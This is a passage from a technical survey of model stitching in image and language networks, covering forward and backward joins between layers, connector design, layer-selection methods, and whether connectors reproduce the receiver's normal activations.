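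The derivation also depends on how deep the sender layer is. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, 2023) found some collapse in most intermediate layers, usually more in deeper ones. Most of the reduction in scatter within classes happened in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means kept growing with depth. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) likewise describes the ratio of scatter within classes to separation between them as falling from layer to layer.

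Neural collapse is therefore a good explanation for the bottom rows of the triangle, where the sender contributes its last blocks, but a weaker one for the middle. Joining block 3 to block 2 also works, though a third block has probably not yet separated images neatly by class. Here the connector may pass on a lot of ordinary visual detail, which the remaining blocks then use to classify the images. Both mechanisms can operate in one matrix, and high accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

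### Driving a digit classifier with colors and noise

Smith and colleagues removed everything except class information to test whether a receiver can work with that alone. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and made versions with colored backgrounds. They joined only matching layers of identical networks, mostly ResNet-18s, using a connector made of a 1x1 convolution between two normalization steps.

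In the first experiment, one network learned to identify the background color and another learned to identify the digit while the color varied at random. The connector was then trained on images in which each digit had its own background color, for example red for every 0. The color network worked as a sender for the digit network at every layer tested, and the stitched network scored higher than the intact digit network on the same images. The color network might still have passed on some information about shape, so the next experiment left the digits out.

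The images were plain patches of color, one color for each of ten classes. The sender was trained only on these patches, and the receiver was an ordinary digit classifier that scored 99.0% on its own task. After training on the color patches, the stitched network reached 100% at every join. The receiver output "0" for red, though nothing in the input resembled a digit.

A convolution applied to a uniform patch of color gives the same output everywhere except near the borders, so the digit classifier must have received nearly uniform grids, even at the shallowest join. It still produced all ten answers correctly. At least in a simple classifier, early layers can lead to each class without detailed spatial patterns.

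Smith and colleagues then used no sender at all. They generated ten random vectors of the right size for the receiver's layer, one per class, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each to train the connector. The digit receiver could classify these too, with no loss of its normal accuracy. When they widened the clusters before the third group of blocks in an ordinary MNIST classifier, accuracy fell from 99.7% at a noise radius of 0.5 to 96.0% at a radius of 1.0. The intact network scored 98%. More scatter therefore lowers accuracy, as the affine argument predicts, although the decline is gentle.

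Another of their experiments comes close to showing that the connector's targets can be chosen freely. They stitched a digit classifier to itself, but trained the connector with every label moved up by one, so that a 7 had to come out as an 8. Stitching that only restored the usual activations would fail at this. The connector worked well in the later layers, where images of each digit form separate groups that it can map to any target. For ordinary black-and-white digits, it always lost some accuracy in the earliest layers. Smith and colleagues suggest that classes are clustered unevenly there, but they did not investigate further.

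They conclude that the joins probably succeeded because the sender's activations were well clustered, whatever the clusters were based on. On this view, the connector and receiver together act as "a complex but fixed probe", a classifier that identifies each input's cluster. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg accept the results in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* and trace the problem to what each network ignores. A network that classifies colors treats a red 3 and a red 8 as the same, but one that classifies digits does not, and ordinary stitching does not detect this difference. Deep and shallow layers differ in a similar way, since the deep layer comes closer to treating all cats as the same.

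Smith and colleagues did not join layers at different depths, so their experiments support the class-information account of the triangle but do not test it. The noise comes closest to a backward stitch, because it gives even the receiver's first blocks the kind of tight class clusters that a real network forms only near its end. But the noise has the receiver's full grid size, with separate random values at every position. Before the second group of blocks in a ResNet-18, for instance, each sample consists of 64 grids of 7 by 7, or 3,136 independent values, whereas a late block of a real sender would supply a coarser grid. The experiments show that a receiver can work from class clusters alone, but not how far real backward stitches rely on them.

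### Why finer distinctions should make it harder

If a backward stitch succeeds mainly by passing on the class, it should get harder as the task requires finer distinctions. In a fully collapsed layer, little of that difficulty would come from fitting more class means into the same space. With enough channels, the angle between two means only falls from about 96 degrees with ten classes to just under 91 with 100.

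Too few channels can cause trouble, and the scatter that remains after training matters more when similar classes have to be kept apart. The version of ResNet-20 that Almudévar and Ortega used ends with 64 channels, which allow at most 65 affinely independent points, so at a single grid position no affine map from that layer could send 100 class means to 100 freely chosen targets. The receiver also has to produce 100 distinct outputs from coarse mosaics, where ten were enough before.

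The most extreme task is reconstructing the input image. If a deep layer has discarded the background, no connector can let it drive a shallow layer to reproduce that background. Almudévar and Ortega place reconstruction at the top of a hierarchy of tasks. They prove that two layers that are interchangeable for a fine-grained task are also interchangeable for any coarser version of it. A perfect reconstruction would be enough for every task that depends only on the image.

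They tested the hierarchy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes grouped into 20 superclasses. Their networks had all been trained on the 100 classes. For the superclasses, they froze the same networks, trained a new linear classifier on top of each, and repeated the stitching. Similarity was almost always at least as high on the 20 superclasses as on the 100 classes. The rare exceptions were among the highest scores, which they attributed to noise in training.

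This agrees with the prediction but doesn't test it directly. The comparison mixes layer pairs of all depths and scores each pair by its worse direction, so the score doesn't show when the backward stitch is easy but the forward one is difficult. Random guessing also scores 5% on 20 equally common superclasses but only 1% on 100 classes, which slightly raises relative accuracy on the coarse task even if nothing else changes.

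Smith and colleagues provide some further evidence with noise. When they stitched 1,000 random clusters into an ImageNet ResNet-50, accuracy was below 5% at the two shallowest joins, 96.6% at the next and 100% beyond that. With only two clusters, the connector reached 100% after one epoch. The failures at the shallow joins are hard to interpret because they trained for 20 epochs without tuning and thought that longer training might help. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* also reports shallow joins in large models where task-loss training missed a much better connector. Having many classes doesn't rule out distant joins, since Balogh and Jelasity obtained high scores between distant layers of a vision transformer on ImageNet. A direct test would keep the same networks and the same pair of layers, vary only how finely the labels divide the images, and report the backward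 accuracy separately.

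## Stitching from shallow layers into much deeper ones

A forward stitch skips some of the receiver's usual processing. If an eight-block sender stops after block 2 and an eight-block receiver takes over after block 6, the connector and the receiver's last two blocks have to do the work of the four missing blocks. The small ResNets tested by Hernandez and colleagues lost accuracy on such joins, although the early activations contain all the information that the later ones do. How well a forward stitch works depends on how much the connector can compute.

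### What an affine connector cannot compute

In the toy network, no affine connector could turn the pair (a, b) into a number with the same sign as the product ab. This is the exclusive-or problem, and a short calculation shows why affine maps fail at it. Any affine map has the form

$$s(a, b) = ua + vb + c$$

The connector's outputs for the two equal pairs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do its outputs for the two unequal pairs, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible. Direct matching also fails. If all four inputs are equally common, the least-squares fit to ab sets u, v and c to zero, so the connector outputs 0 for every input.

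A very small nonlinear connector solves the problem:

$$T(a, b) = \max(0, a + b) + \max(0, -a - b) - 1$$

It gives +1 for equal pairs and −1 for unequal ones. But this connector has done the whole task, and the receiver only has to read the sign.

In a real network, the receiver's remaining layers can do some of the missing computation, but they have less capacity for it when the join comes later. If only the final linear classifier remains, an affine connector followed by that classifier is a single affine map, so the stitched network can do no better than a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on a layer's activations. For a join from the first block of a ResNet-18 to its classifier, with the grid shrunk by averaging, the probe would have only 64 inputs per image, the average response of each early channel.

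Stitching convolutional networks also has a spatial limit. A ResNet-18 block contains two 3x3 convolutions, so each position in its output can draw on a 5x5 area of its input. Skipping several blocks removes several rounds of this mixing, and a 1x1 connector replaces none of it. Shrinking the grid combines neighboring cells, but only crudely.

### A sanity check in 2021

Csiszárik and colleagues tested forward joins between two ResNet-20s trained on the same CIFAR-10 images in different orders. They used seven positions, from the first convolution to the third stage, which allow 21 forward joins. When the grids differed in size, they shrank the larger one by max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch. They then trained a 1x1 connector on task loss.

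The results appear in two heatmaps, without discussion of individual joins. One shows relative accuracy on a scale from 0.5 to 1.0. The other shows the cross-entropy between the stitched network's outputs and the receiver's, a penalty for disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 0.6. If those scales cover all the results, even the worst forward join kept about half of the receiver's accuracy, while guessing would have kept about 11%. The outputs also came much closer to the receiver's than in ResNet-20s joined at matching layers without a connector, where the cross-entropy averaged 4.69.

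Forward stitching between small ResNets therefore seems to lose accuracy without failing completely. Csiszárik and colleagues trained their connectors for up to 30 epochs, compared with four in the 2022 experiment, which may have helped. Max pooling may also have helped because it is nonlinear and passes on whether a feature appears anywhere in a patch, which is information that deeper layers of an image classifier need.

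### How the loss grows with the gap

Residual networks and transformers are more tolerant of short gaps than the toy example suggests, because each block adds a correction to its input. Leaving aside changes of size and any operation applied after the addition, the activations n blocks after block i are

$$x_{i+n} = x_i + F_{i+1}(x_i) + F_{i+2}(x_{i+1}) + \cdots + F_{i+n}(x_{i+n-1})$$

where each F is one block's correction. A connector that skips one block can pass $x_i$ through and only has to approximate a single correction. Over a longer gap it has to approximate the whole sum from $x_i$ alone. The later corrections depend on the results of earlier ones, so the sum usually becomes less like an affine function of $x_i$ as the gap grows.

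Pan, Cai and Zhuang (2023), in *Stitchable Neural Networks*, removed half of the 12 blocks from DeiT-B, a vision transformer, without adding connectors, and measured its accuracy on ImageNet. They had randomly skipped blocks often during training to make the network more tolerant of missing blocks.

| Blocks removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| Every other block | 72.7% |
| Last six | 52.7% |
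| First six | 0.2% |

The last three versions all run six blocks. Skipping six blocks in separate gaps of one lowers accuracy by about 9 percentage points, while skipping them in a single gap lowers it by 29 points at the end of the network and removes nearly all of it at the start. Part of the loss occurs because the activations are in a format the next block wasn't trained on, which a trained connector could correct. The table therefore shows roughly how much harder long gaps are, but not how well the best affine connector would bridge them.

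### Shortcuts inside language models

A language model also passes a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) through a series of blocks that add corrections. The tuned lens, a tool for inspecting these models, uses an affine map trained for each layer to convert that layer's output into the form that the last layer normally produces. The model's own output step then turns the result into a prediction of the next token. This is forward self-stitching with the longest possible gap from each layer. The predictions generally get closer to the model's final ones as the starting layer gets deeper and the gap shorter.

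A map applied to each token separately also cannot move information between tokens, which is a handicap in a language model. Suppose the model has to continue "The capital of France is". In early layers, the activations at "is" may contain nothing about France, because a later attention step brings that information over from the earlier word. If the shortcut skips that step, no map that works on "is" alone, however complex, can recover the country, even though the information is present elsewhere in the layer.

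*SafeDepth* (2026) addresses part of this problem in a system that chooses which layers to run for each token. When the system skips a layer for a token, a small adapter uses the incoming activations to approximate the layer's output. The system still computes the parts of the layer that let later tokens look up information from that token. Before the system learns which layers to skip, each adapter is trained to match the full layer's output in both distance and direction. This is a form of direct matching across a single layer, the shortest possible gap.

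For longer gaps, *JetSpec++* (2026) uses much more powerful adapters. It speeds up a large language model by having a smaller draft model propose text for the large model to check. The draft model reads activations from five of the large model's layers, and an adapter predicts those activations before the large model computes them. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, these are layers 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33, counting from zero.

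Each part of the adapter starts as a copy of some of the large model's own layers. The three parts for the shallower activations copy one layer each, and the two for the deepest copy four and five, for a total of 12 layers, a third as many as in the whole model. The copied layers are then trained to match the true activations. On two sets of math problems, the predicted activations gave 95% of the benefit of replacing outdated activations with the true ones. Because an adapter of this kind has several attention layers of its own, its success at predicting deep activations is not evidence that shallow and deep layers hold similar representations.

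### Nonlinear connectors between distant layers

Traft applied a similar idea to image classifiers, leaving both networks' weights frozen. The method interpolates the sender's grid to the size the receiver needs and uses nonlinear adapters instead of an affine map. To save computation, some adapters have a bottleneck, which reduces the number of channels before expanding it to match the receiver. In one example, Traft joined the lower layers of a ResNet-50 to the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer that also works in stages with shrinking grids. The stitched network's ImageNet accuracy was close to the original networks' accuracy.

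What this result says about the two networks' layers depends on how much of the work the adapter did. Its size is a poor guide to that, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose the join runs from the end of ResNet-50's first stage, which has 256 channels, to the start of the blocks in Swin-Tiny's last stage, which take 768. At each grid position:

| Connector | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Affine map | 197,376 |
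| Two affine maps with a nonlinear step between them, 768 numbers wide | 787,968 |
| The same with a bottleneck of 64 numbers | 66,368 |

The bottleneck version has a third as many parameters as the plain affine map, yet it can compute functions that the affine map cannot. The exclusive-or connector needed only two nonlinear units. An adapter with few parameters may therefore still perform an important part of the classification.

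Relative depth may also understate how much processing the receiver can do. A join just before Swin-Tiny's last stage leaves two of its 12 blocks, or a sixth of the network by relative depth, but those two blocks hold about half of the network's parameters. They also contain attention, so they can still combine information from different parts of the image.

Bansal and colleagues' control, an untrained sender, would not show how much the adapter and the receiver each contribute. Shallow untrained layers preserve much of the image, so a good result with them could come from either a capable adapter or a capable receiver. A better control would keep the sender and the adapter but replace the receiver's upper layers with a single linear classifier. If accuracy hardly changed after retraining the adapter, the adapter would be contributing far more than the receiver. If accuracy fell sharply,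 the receiver's trained layers would be contributing something the adapter could not easily supply. Traft's near-original accuracy is compatible with either outcome.

The same control would be useful beyond Traft's experiments, since nonlinear connectors are becoming common. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* also uses small multilayer networks to connect large vision models.

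### How engineers choose which layers to join

Engineers stitch networks mainly to get models of intermediate size. Developers often release a model in a few sizes, and a device may need something in between. Joining the first layers of a small model to the last layers of a larger one produces such a model with little compute. But two 12-block networks have 144 possible pairs of blocks, so engineers need a way to choose a pair without training every combination.

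Pan and colleagues choose which layers to join by position, pairing layers at roughly equal relative depth when the networks differ in length. They used the tiny, small and base versions of DeiT, which all have 12 blocks, and let each block join the block at the same position in the next larger network or one position to either side. That gives 34 joins for each of two pairs of networks, or 71 models including the three originals. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly as more blocks came from the larger network. A model with six blocks from the tiny network followed by six from the small one reached 76.5%, compared with 70.6% for the tiny network and 79.5% for the small one after the same joint training.

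Pan and colleagues also tried allowing joins up to three positions apart. Most of the resulting networks performed well, but some performed poorly, which they attributed to less similar activations. Another possible reason is that nearby joins share a connector, and each connector in this test served 16 pairs of layers, compared with four in the standard setup. Fine-tuning also changed the original networks' weights, because training the connectors alone worked well for only some joins. The results are therefore weaker evidence about layer compatibility than stitching with frozen networks would be.

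*Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) turns the position rule into a score:

$$S_P = 1 - c\,(p_a - p_b)^2$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ measure how far along their networks the two layers are, and c sets the penalty for a mismatch. Pairs that no suitable connector can join get −1. Because the difference is squared, a forward gap and a backward gap of the same size get the same score, although they gave very different accuracies in the small ResNets.

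Another approach compares the activations themselves. Teerapittayanon, Comiter and colleagues (2023), in *StitchNet*, used CKA to choose which fragments of trained networks to combine. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ReStNet*, compute CKA for every pair of layers and take the highest-scoring pair that fits a size limit. They put the larger network's layers first, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' order, and train only the connector. CKA also ignores direction, so layer 3 of one network and layer 9 of another get the same score whether the join runs from 3 to 9 or from 9 to 3.

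Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, compare what a linear probe can predict from each layer. For each pair, they measure how much the sender's probe predictions differ from the receiver's, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. They divide this by how much the receiver's next block changes its own probe's predictions:

$$\Gamma(i, j) = \frac{D(P_i^{\text{sender}}, P_j^{\text{receiver}})}{D(P_j^{\text{receiver}}, P_{j+1}^{\text{receiver}})}$$

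Here D is the average divergence over a set of images, and a lower score is better. The numerator is small when the layers' probes make similar predictions. The denominator is large when the join comes just before a block that does a lot of processing, on the theory that such a block can compensate for some of the mismatch.

Unlike CKA, KL divergence depends on direction. Suppose there are two classes, and one layer's probe gives probabilities of 90% and 10% while the other's gives 50% each. The divergence is 0.37 if the more confident layer is the sender and 0.51 if it is the receiver. Other things being equal, the divergence is therefore higher for the forward join, which agrees with the stitching results.

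Sanyal and colleagues scored each method by the area under a curve of accuracy against computation, where higher is better. In their main comparison on Swin, a family of vision transformers, they used KLAS to choose both the networks and the layers. In a separate comparison, they kept Pan and colleagues' choice of networks and changed only the layer pairs.

| Test | Position | KLAS | KLAS joins also chosen by position |
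|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, networks and layers chosen | 0.8345 | 0.8950 | not applicable |
| Swin, only layers chosen | 0.835 | 0.842 | 28 of 38 |
| DeiT, only layers chosen | 0.731 | 0.743 | 40 of 66 |

Most of the gain on Swin came from choosing different networks, particularly from joining the tiny version directly to the base version. Choosing better layer pairs added only 0.007, and the position rule would have selected most of those pairs anyway. Choosing pairs by CKA scored 0.8124 on Swin, below the position rule. Relative depth is therefore a good default for networks of the same family, although probes can improve on it a little.

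Stitching by position did slightly worse than KLAS in language models too. Sanyal and colleagues joined the first layers of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to the last layers of one with 3 billion, and scored the answers by how many words they shared with reference answers. A 1.4-billion-parameter model stitched by KLAS scored 0.593, compared with 0.576 for a 1.6-billion-parameter model stitched by position. Both were fine-tuned for ten epochs after stitching.

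These comparisons hardly test large gaps in depth. On Swin, both methods join layers only within the same stage, and fine-tuning lets the layers around the join adapt. Backward stitches also repeat layers, which adds computation, so engineers who want the most accuracy for a given amount of computation have little reason to look for them, even if they work. The fact that these methods favor joins between layers at similar depths therefore doesn't show that more distant layers are incompatible.

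## Whether the connector imitates the receiver's normal activations

Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the connector in a backward stitch sends the receiver unusual activations that happen to lead to the right class, instead of rebuilding the receiver's normal ones. They called this the hacking hypothesis. They could not test it from accuracy alone, so they measured the connector's output directly.

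### Three distances

For each pair of layers, they trained one connector on task loss, as usual, and another only to reproduce the receiver's normal activations. They then compared three sets of activations for every image: those the intact receiver produces at that layer (E, for "expected"), the output of the connector trained on task loss (V, for "vanilla"), and the output of the connector trained for similarity (S). They calculated the mean squared difference between each pair of sets.

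The distance ES is a baseline for how closely a connector can imitate the layer. Hernandez and colleagues expected EV to be many orders of magnitude larger than ES if the task-loss connector was hacking the receiver. EV was usually larger, but by less than they had hoped, so they could not conclude that hacking was likely.

The tables have four unlabeled rows, so readers cannot match the numbers to particular conditions. The rows may be the four combinations of trained and untrained sender and receiver, but that is a guess. Across all layer pairs, the average EV was 1.7 to 2.8 times the average ES in three rows and about 1,000 times in the fourth.

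The ratio of EV to ES is also a poor test of the hypothesis. If S comes from the best possible affine fit, the three distances obey a simple rule:

$$\text{EV} = \text{ES} + \text{SV}$$

The errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with every affine function of the sender's activations. The difference between the two connectors' outputs is such a function, so the squared distances add up as in Pythagoras's theorem. ES measures the part of the receiver's normal activations that no affine connector could recover from the sender, and SV measures how far task-loss training moved the connector's output from the best affine imitation.

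If a sender has lost most of the detail that a shallow layer normally holds, ES might be 9 and SV 1. EV would then be 10, only slightly above ES, so the ratio would not indicate hacking even though both connectors produce very abnormal activations. In three of the four rows, ES made up between about a third and three-fifths of EV, so the baseline connector was itself far from its target. Raw squared error also depends on scale. An error of 0.05 is serious in a layer whose activations vary by 0.1 but trivial in one where they vary by 10, and the published averages mix layers of every depth.

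Hernandez and colleagues also joined intermediate layers to the start of a network, so the connector produced an image they could look at. The images lost detail as the sender layer got deeper, but showed no other pattern.

### A detector for each layer

Balogh and Jelasity tested whether a trained detector could tell the connector's activations from the receiver's normal ones. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers to classify CIFAR-10 images, each from different random starting weights. The ResNets averaged 93.6% accuracy and the transformers 88.9%. They then used 22,880 connectors to join every block to every other block, within each network and between all pairs of networks of the same type.

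Each layer they tested as a receiver got its own detector, a full-sized network that takes that layer's activations as input. The detector first learns to classify the images from these activations. For an activation a, it gives each class c a score $z_c(a)$, and the scores combine into a single number called the energy:

$$E(a) = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c(a)}$$

The energy is low when at least one class gets a high score. With three classes, scores of 10, 0 and 0 give an energy of about −10, while scores of 1, 1 and 1 give about −2.1.

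In a second round of training, Balogh and Jelasity passed unrelated images through the receiver's first layers and gave the detector the resulting activations alongside ordinary ones. The training pushed the energy of ordinary activations below −25 and the energy of activations from unrelated images above −7.

They then compared the energies of the connector's outputs with those of the receiver's normal activations. Their score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen connector output has a higher energy than a randomly chosen normal activation. A score of 50% means energy can't separate the two groups, and 100% means it separates them completely. Below 50%, the connector's outputs look more typical than the normal activations.

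The detectors learned what is abnormal from unfamiliar images and never trained on a connector's output. A score near 100% is therefore strong evidence that the connector's activations are unusual. A score near 50% is weaker evidence that they are normal, because they may differ from normal activations in ways that don't affect the energy.

### Accurate and abnormal

The first table gives relative accuracy, in percent, for a ResNet-18 stitched to itself with task-loss training. Rows are sender blocks and columns are receiver blocks, so backward stitches are below the diagonal.

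| Sender | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98 | 95 | 86 | 74 | 62 | 49 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 94 | 84 | 70 | 57 | 45 |
| 3 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 87 | 74 | 63 |
| 4 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 92 | 82 | 70 |
| 5 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 95 | 88 |
| 6 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| 7 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
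| 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The second table gives the AUROC for the same joins, also in percent.

| Sender | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 56 | 73 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| 2 | 53 | 52 | 65 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |
| 3 | 100 | 59 | 65 | 64 | 99 | 92 | 100 | 96 |
| 4 | 100 | 75 | 79 | 55 | 84 | 93 | 100 | 95 |
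| 5 | 100 | 95 | 75 | 51 | 60 | 88 | 88 | 90 |
| 6 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 65 | 87 | 89 | 92 | 89 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 91 | 29 | 88 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 86 | 10 | 70 |

The accuracies form the same triangle. All 28 backward stitches keep at least 97% of the network's accuracy, while some forward stitches keep only 40%. Here, accuracy falls gradually as the forward gap widens, with no sharp boundary at the diagonal, and a gap of one block lowers it by at most 2%.

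The detector scores have no such asymmetry. They are close to 100% in both far corners and average about 90% on each side of the diagonal. These averages count the single score of 10% as 90%, because reversing the detector's predictions would give that score. Joining block 8 to block 1 and joining block 1 to block 8 both produce highly abnormal activations, yet the first keeps all of the accuracy and the second keeps 40%. Abnormal activations therefore can't be the whole reason backward stitches work. The sender also has to supply the class in a form an affine connector can use, which block 8 does and block 1 does not.

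Some of the shorter backward stitches look normal to the detector. The join from block 3 to block 2 scores 59% and from block 5 to block 4 scores 51%, although both have to enlarge the grid. These connectors may actually be recovering most of what the earlier block holds. The scores fit the idea that joins in the middle of the triangle rely on ordinary visual detail, while the longest joins rely mainly on class information.

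The join from block 8 to block 7 scored 10%. This is likely because block 8 separates the classes more cleanly, so its connector gives block 7's detector stronger evidence for a class than block 7 normally provides.

Balogh and Jelasity also found high accuracy alongside abnormal activations when they joined separately trained networks, and in the vision transformers. In most cases the detector could completely separate the connector's outputs from the receiver's normal activations. The main exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to the layer at the same position in another network. In the transformers, and toward the end of the ResNets, even joins between matching layers often produced abnormal activations.

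Direct matching, by contrast, gave high accuracy only when its activations were normal according to the detector.

### Grid size, transformers and ImageNet

The detector might be picking up only smoothness, since an enlarged grid is smoother than a real one. The first column of the AUROC table makes this plausible. Blocks 1 and 2 have the same grid size and score near 50%, while every sender with a smaller grid scores 100%.

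Balogh and Jelasity tested this with the ResNet that keeps one grid size throughout, training a detector for each layer. Connectors trained on task loss still gave abnormal outputs between distant layers. Direct matching also reached high accuracy in this network, and its activations looked normal. Results from the vision transformers, where no connector has to resize anything, support the same conclusion.

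Distant joins also worked on ImageNet after five epochs of training, but Balogh and Jelasity ran their detectors only on networks trained for CIFAR-10. It is still untested whether the ImageNet joins rely on abnormal activations.

### Abnormal activations without missing information

Balogh and Jelasity explain their results by saying that task-loss training creates out-of-distribution activations that fool the receiver. The detector scores are good evidence that the connector did not reproduce the receiver's normal activations, but not that the sender had lost the information needed to do so.

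In one case on the diagonal of the AUROC table, Balogh and Jelasity joined block 6 to itself and started training from the perfect connector, which leaves its input unchanged. Training on the task loss still moved the connector away from that starting point, and its output ended up with an AUROC of 89%. The training objective doesn't keep the connector's output close to normal activations, and the loss can keep falling after accuracy stops improving, because more confident correct answers have a lower loss. The same drift can happen in a long backward stitch, whether or not the sender has kept the detail.

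In terms of the earlier rule, the detector responds to EV as a whole and can't separate ES from SV. Direct matching comes closer to measuring ES. If it produces activations that look normal and the receiver classifies them correctly, an affine map can recover enough of the receiver's layer from the sender. If direct matching fails, the sender may lack the information or contain it in a form that no affine map can extract.

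This drift also weakens task-loss accuracy as a measure of similarity. By this measure, a layer of a ResNet-18 often matched another layer of the same network better than it matched itself. Balogh and Jelasity still consider the method suitable for showing a *lack* of similarity. They reason that if a connector fails even when it can use any activations that work, the layers are probably incompatible. This holds only if training finds a good connector, which can't be taken for granted in large models.

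### Why direct matching did badly in 2022

In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues could not get high accuracy from connectors trained to produce activations similar to the receiver's normal ones, even with 30 epochs of training instead of four. Balogh and Jelasity later got much better results from direct matching on networks of similar design. The first result seemed to show that imitation was impossible, but the second suggests that it often works, and this difference needs explaining.

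Hernandez and colleagues thought that a connector trained without the task has no information about which directions in the receiver's layer matter most, but that can't be the explanation for an exact least-squares fit. Each output channel of an affine connector has its own weights, so fitting one channel better never makes another worse. Counting errors in the important channels more heavily would therefore leave the solution unchanged. It would change the result only if something constrained the weights, such as unfinished training or a penalty on large weights.

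Balogh and Jelasity solved the least-squares problem exactly, using all the grid positions of 100 images. Hernandez and colleagues trained their connectors gradually, and their settings included a weight decay of 0.01, which constantly pulls the weights toward zero. If they used the same settings for the similarity connectors and averaged the error over C output channels, a sender direction with variance v would keep only this fraction of its least-squares weight:

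$$\frac{v}{v + 0.005\,C}$$

With 64 channels and a variance of 0.32, half of the weight is lost, rising to almost 90% with 512 channels. The connector's output would then be much too weak, whatever the sender had retained. Nobody has tested this possible explanation, and other differences between the experiments, such as how each enlarged the grid, could also contribute.

Solving for the connector exactly doesn't guarantee that the stitched network will be accurate. Csiszárik and colleagues also solved for it directly, and accuracy still collapsed at several layers of their ResNet-20s. It held up fairly well in the middle of those networks and at almost every layer of a plain ten-layer network. Their ResNet-20s have 16 to 64 channels per layer, compared with 64 to 512 in ResNet-18, so the fit had fewer sender channels to use.

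Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether direct-matching accuracy falls when useful information is removed. They simplified a layer's activations step by step, keeping fewer and fewer of their main directions, and compared the drop in direct-matching accuracy with the drop in a linear probe's accuracy. Across ResNets and transformers on three datasets, the rank correlation between the two drops was 0.86 to 0.92. Direct matching worked less well on harder tasks. On ImageNet, especially in the transformers, it gave very low similarity within a single network toward the later layers. Balogh and Jelasity suggest the task may have been too complex for such small networks.

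### Asking for more than the right label

Later researchers have tried objectives between task loss, which doesn't constrain the activations, and direct matching, which ignores how the receiver uses them. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* repeats the warning that task losses are more likely to produce out-of-distribution activations. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) studies self-driving systems whose perception component changes after an update. It trains a convolutional connector on a weighted sum of task loss and distance from the target activations.

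In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg compare several objectives and add one of their own, functional latent alignment. The connector has to match the receiver's activations at the join and at every later layer except the output:

$$\frac{1}{k-j} \sum_{l=j}^{k-1} \frac{\| g_{j+1:l}(T(f_{\le i}(x))) - g_{\le l}(x) \|}{\| g_{\le l}(x) \|}$$

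Here $g_{j+1:l}$ is the receiver's layers from j + 1 to l. In the first term, where l = j, it leaves the connector's output unchanged. Each difference is divided by the size of the normal activations so that layers with large activations don't dominate. The objective penalizes an error at the join lightly if the later layers remove it and heavily if they amplify it.

| Objective | What the connector has to match |
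|---|---|
| Task loss with labels | The correct class |
| Task loss with soft labels | The receiver's output probabilities |
| Direct matching | The receiver's activations at the join |
| Functional latent alignment | Its activations at the join and at later layers |
| Final-feature matching | Its last activations before the output |

Changing the objective alone did not solve the problem. Athanasiadis and his coauthors joined a sender trained on one set of ten ImageNet classes to a CIFAR-10 receiver. They trained the connector on CIFAR-10 images with an added colored pixel that revealed the class, which neither network had seen before. Connectors learned to exploit the pixel under every training objective, including direct matching. So even when a connector produces activations close to the receiver's normal ones, the two networks may rely on different features of the image.

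Invariance-aware stitching changes the training images instead. For each ordinary image, it starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels over 200 steps until the sender's activations at the join are almost the same as for the original. The synthetic image usually looks nothing like the original to a person. The connector is trained on these synthetic images to reproduce the receiver's own response to them, then tested on ordinary images.

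If differences that don't affect the sender don't affect the receiver either, the receiver responds to a synthetic image much as it would to the original, and the connector learns a mapping that also works on real images. If they do affect the receiver, its responses are misleading targets and the stitched network fails the test. The method needs an objective that uses the receiver's responses, so labels alone are not enough.

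Athanasiadis and his coauthors applied invariance-aware stitching to a sender that had learned to classify CIFAR-10 images by a colored pixel. With ordinary stitching, this network's deep layers appeared compatible with those of a normal CIFAR-10 network, whichever objective the researchers used. With the invariance-aware version, agreement soon fell to chance. The method also nearly eliminated the use of unfamiliar pixel clues in most cases, and it revealed differences between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors.

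It isn't a settled standard. In a larger vision transformer, the soft-label version failed to find the obvious connector when the sender and receiver were the same network. The experiments also cover only matching layers, and extending them to different depths is not straightforward. In self-stitching, two images with the same activations at block 7 must get the same final answer, so the soft-label version would detect no problem with a join from block 7 to block 2. Direct matching might, because the two images' activations can still differ at block 2.

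### Matching the receiver's final features

For large vision models, *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* proposes final-feature matching, which trains the connector so that the receiver's last activations before the output are close to their normal values. Mai and colleagues tested it mainly on satellite images with two 24-layer models, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. Their usual connector was a two-layer nonlinear network.

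Direct matching left only a small error at the join, but the receiver's later layers could turn it into a much larger difference in the final features, especially after a shallow join. Final-feature matching reduced that difference and kept the activations at the join about as close to normal as direct matching did. Training through the receiver therefore need not produce abnormal activations. Matching the full set of final features constrains the connector much more tightly than matching a class label, which many kinds of activations can produce.

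The main benefit was a better starting point for task-loss training. The table gives accuracy with DINOv2 as the sender and SigLIP2 as the receiver.

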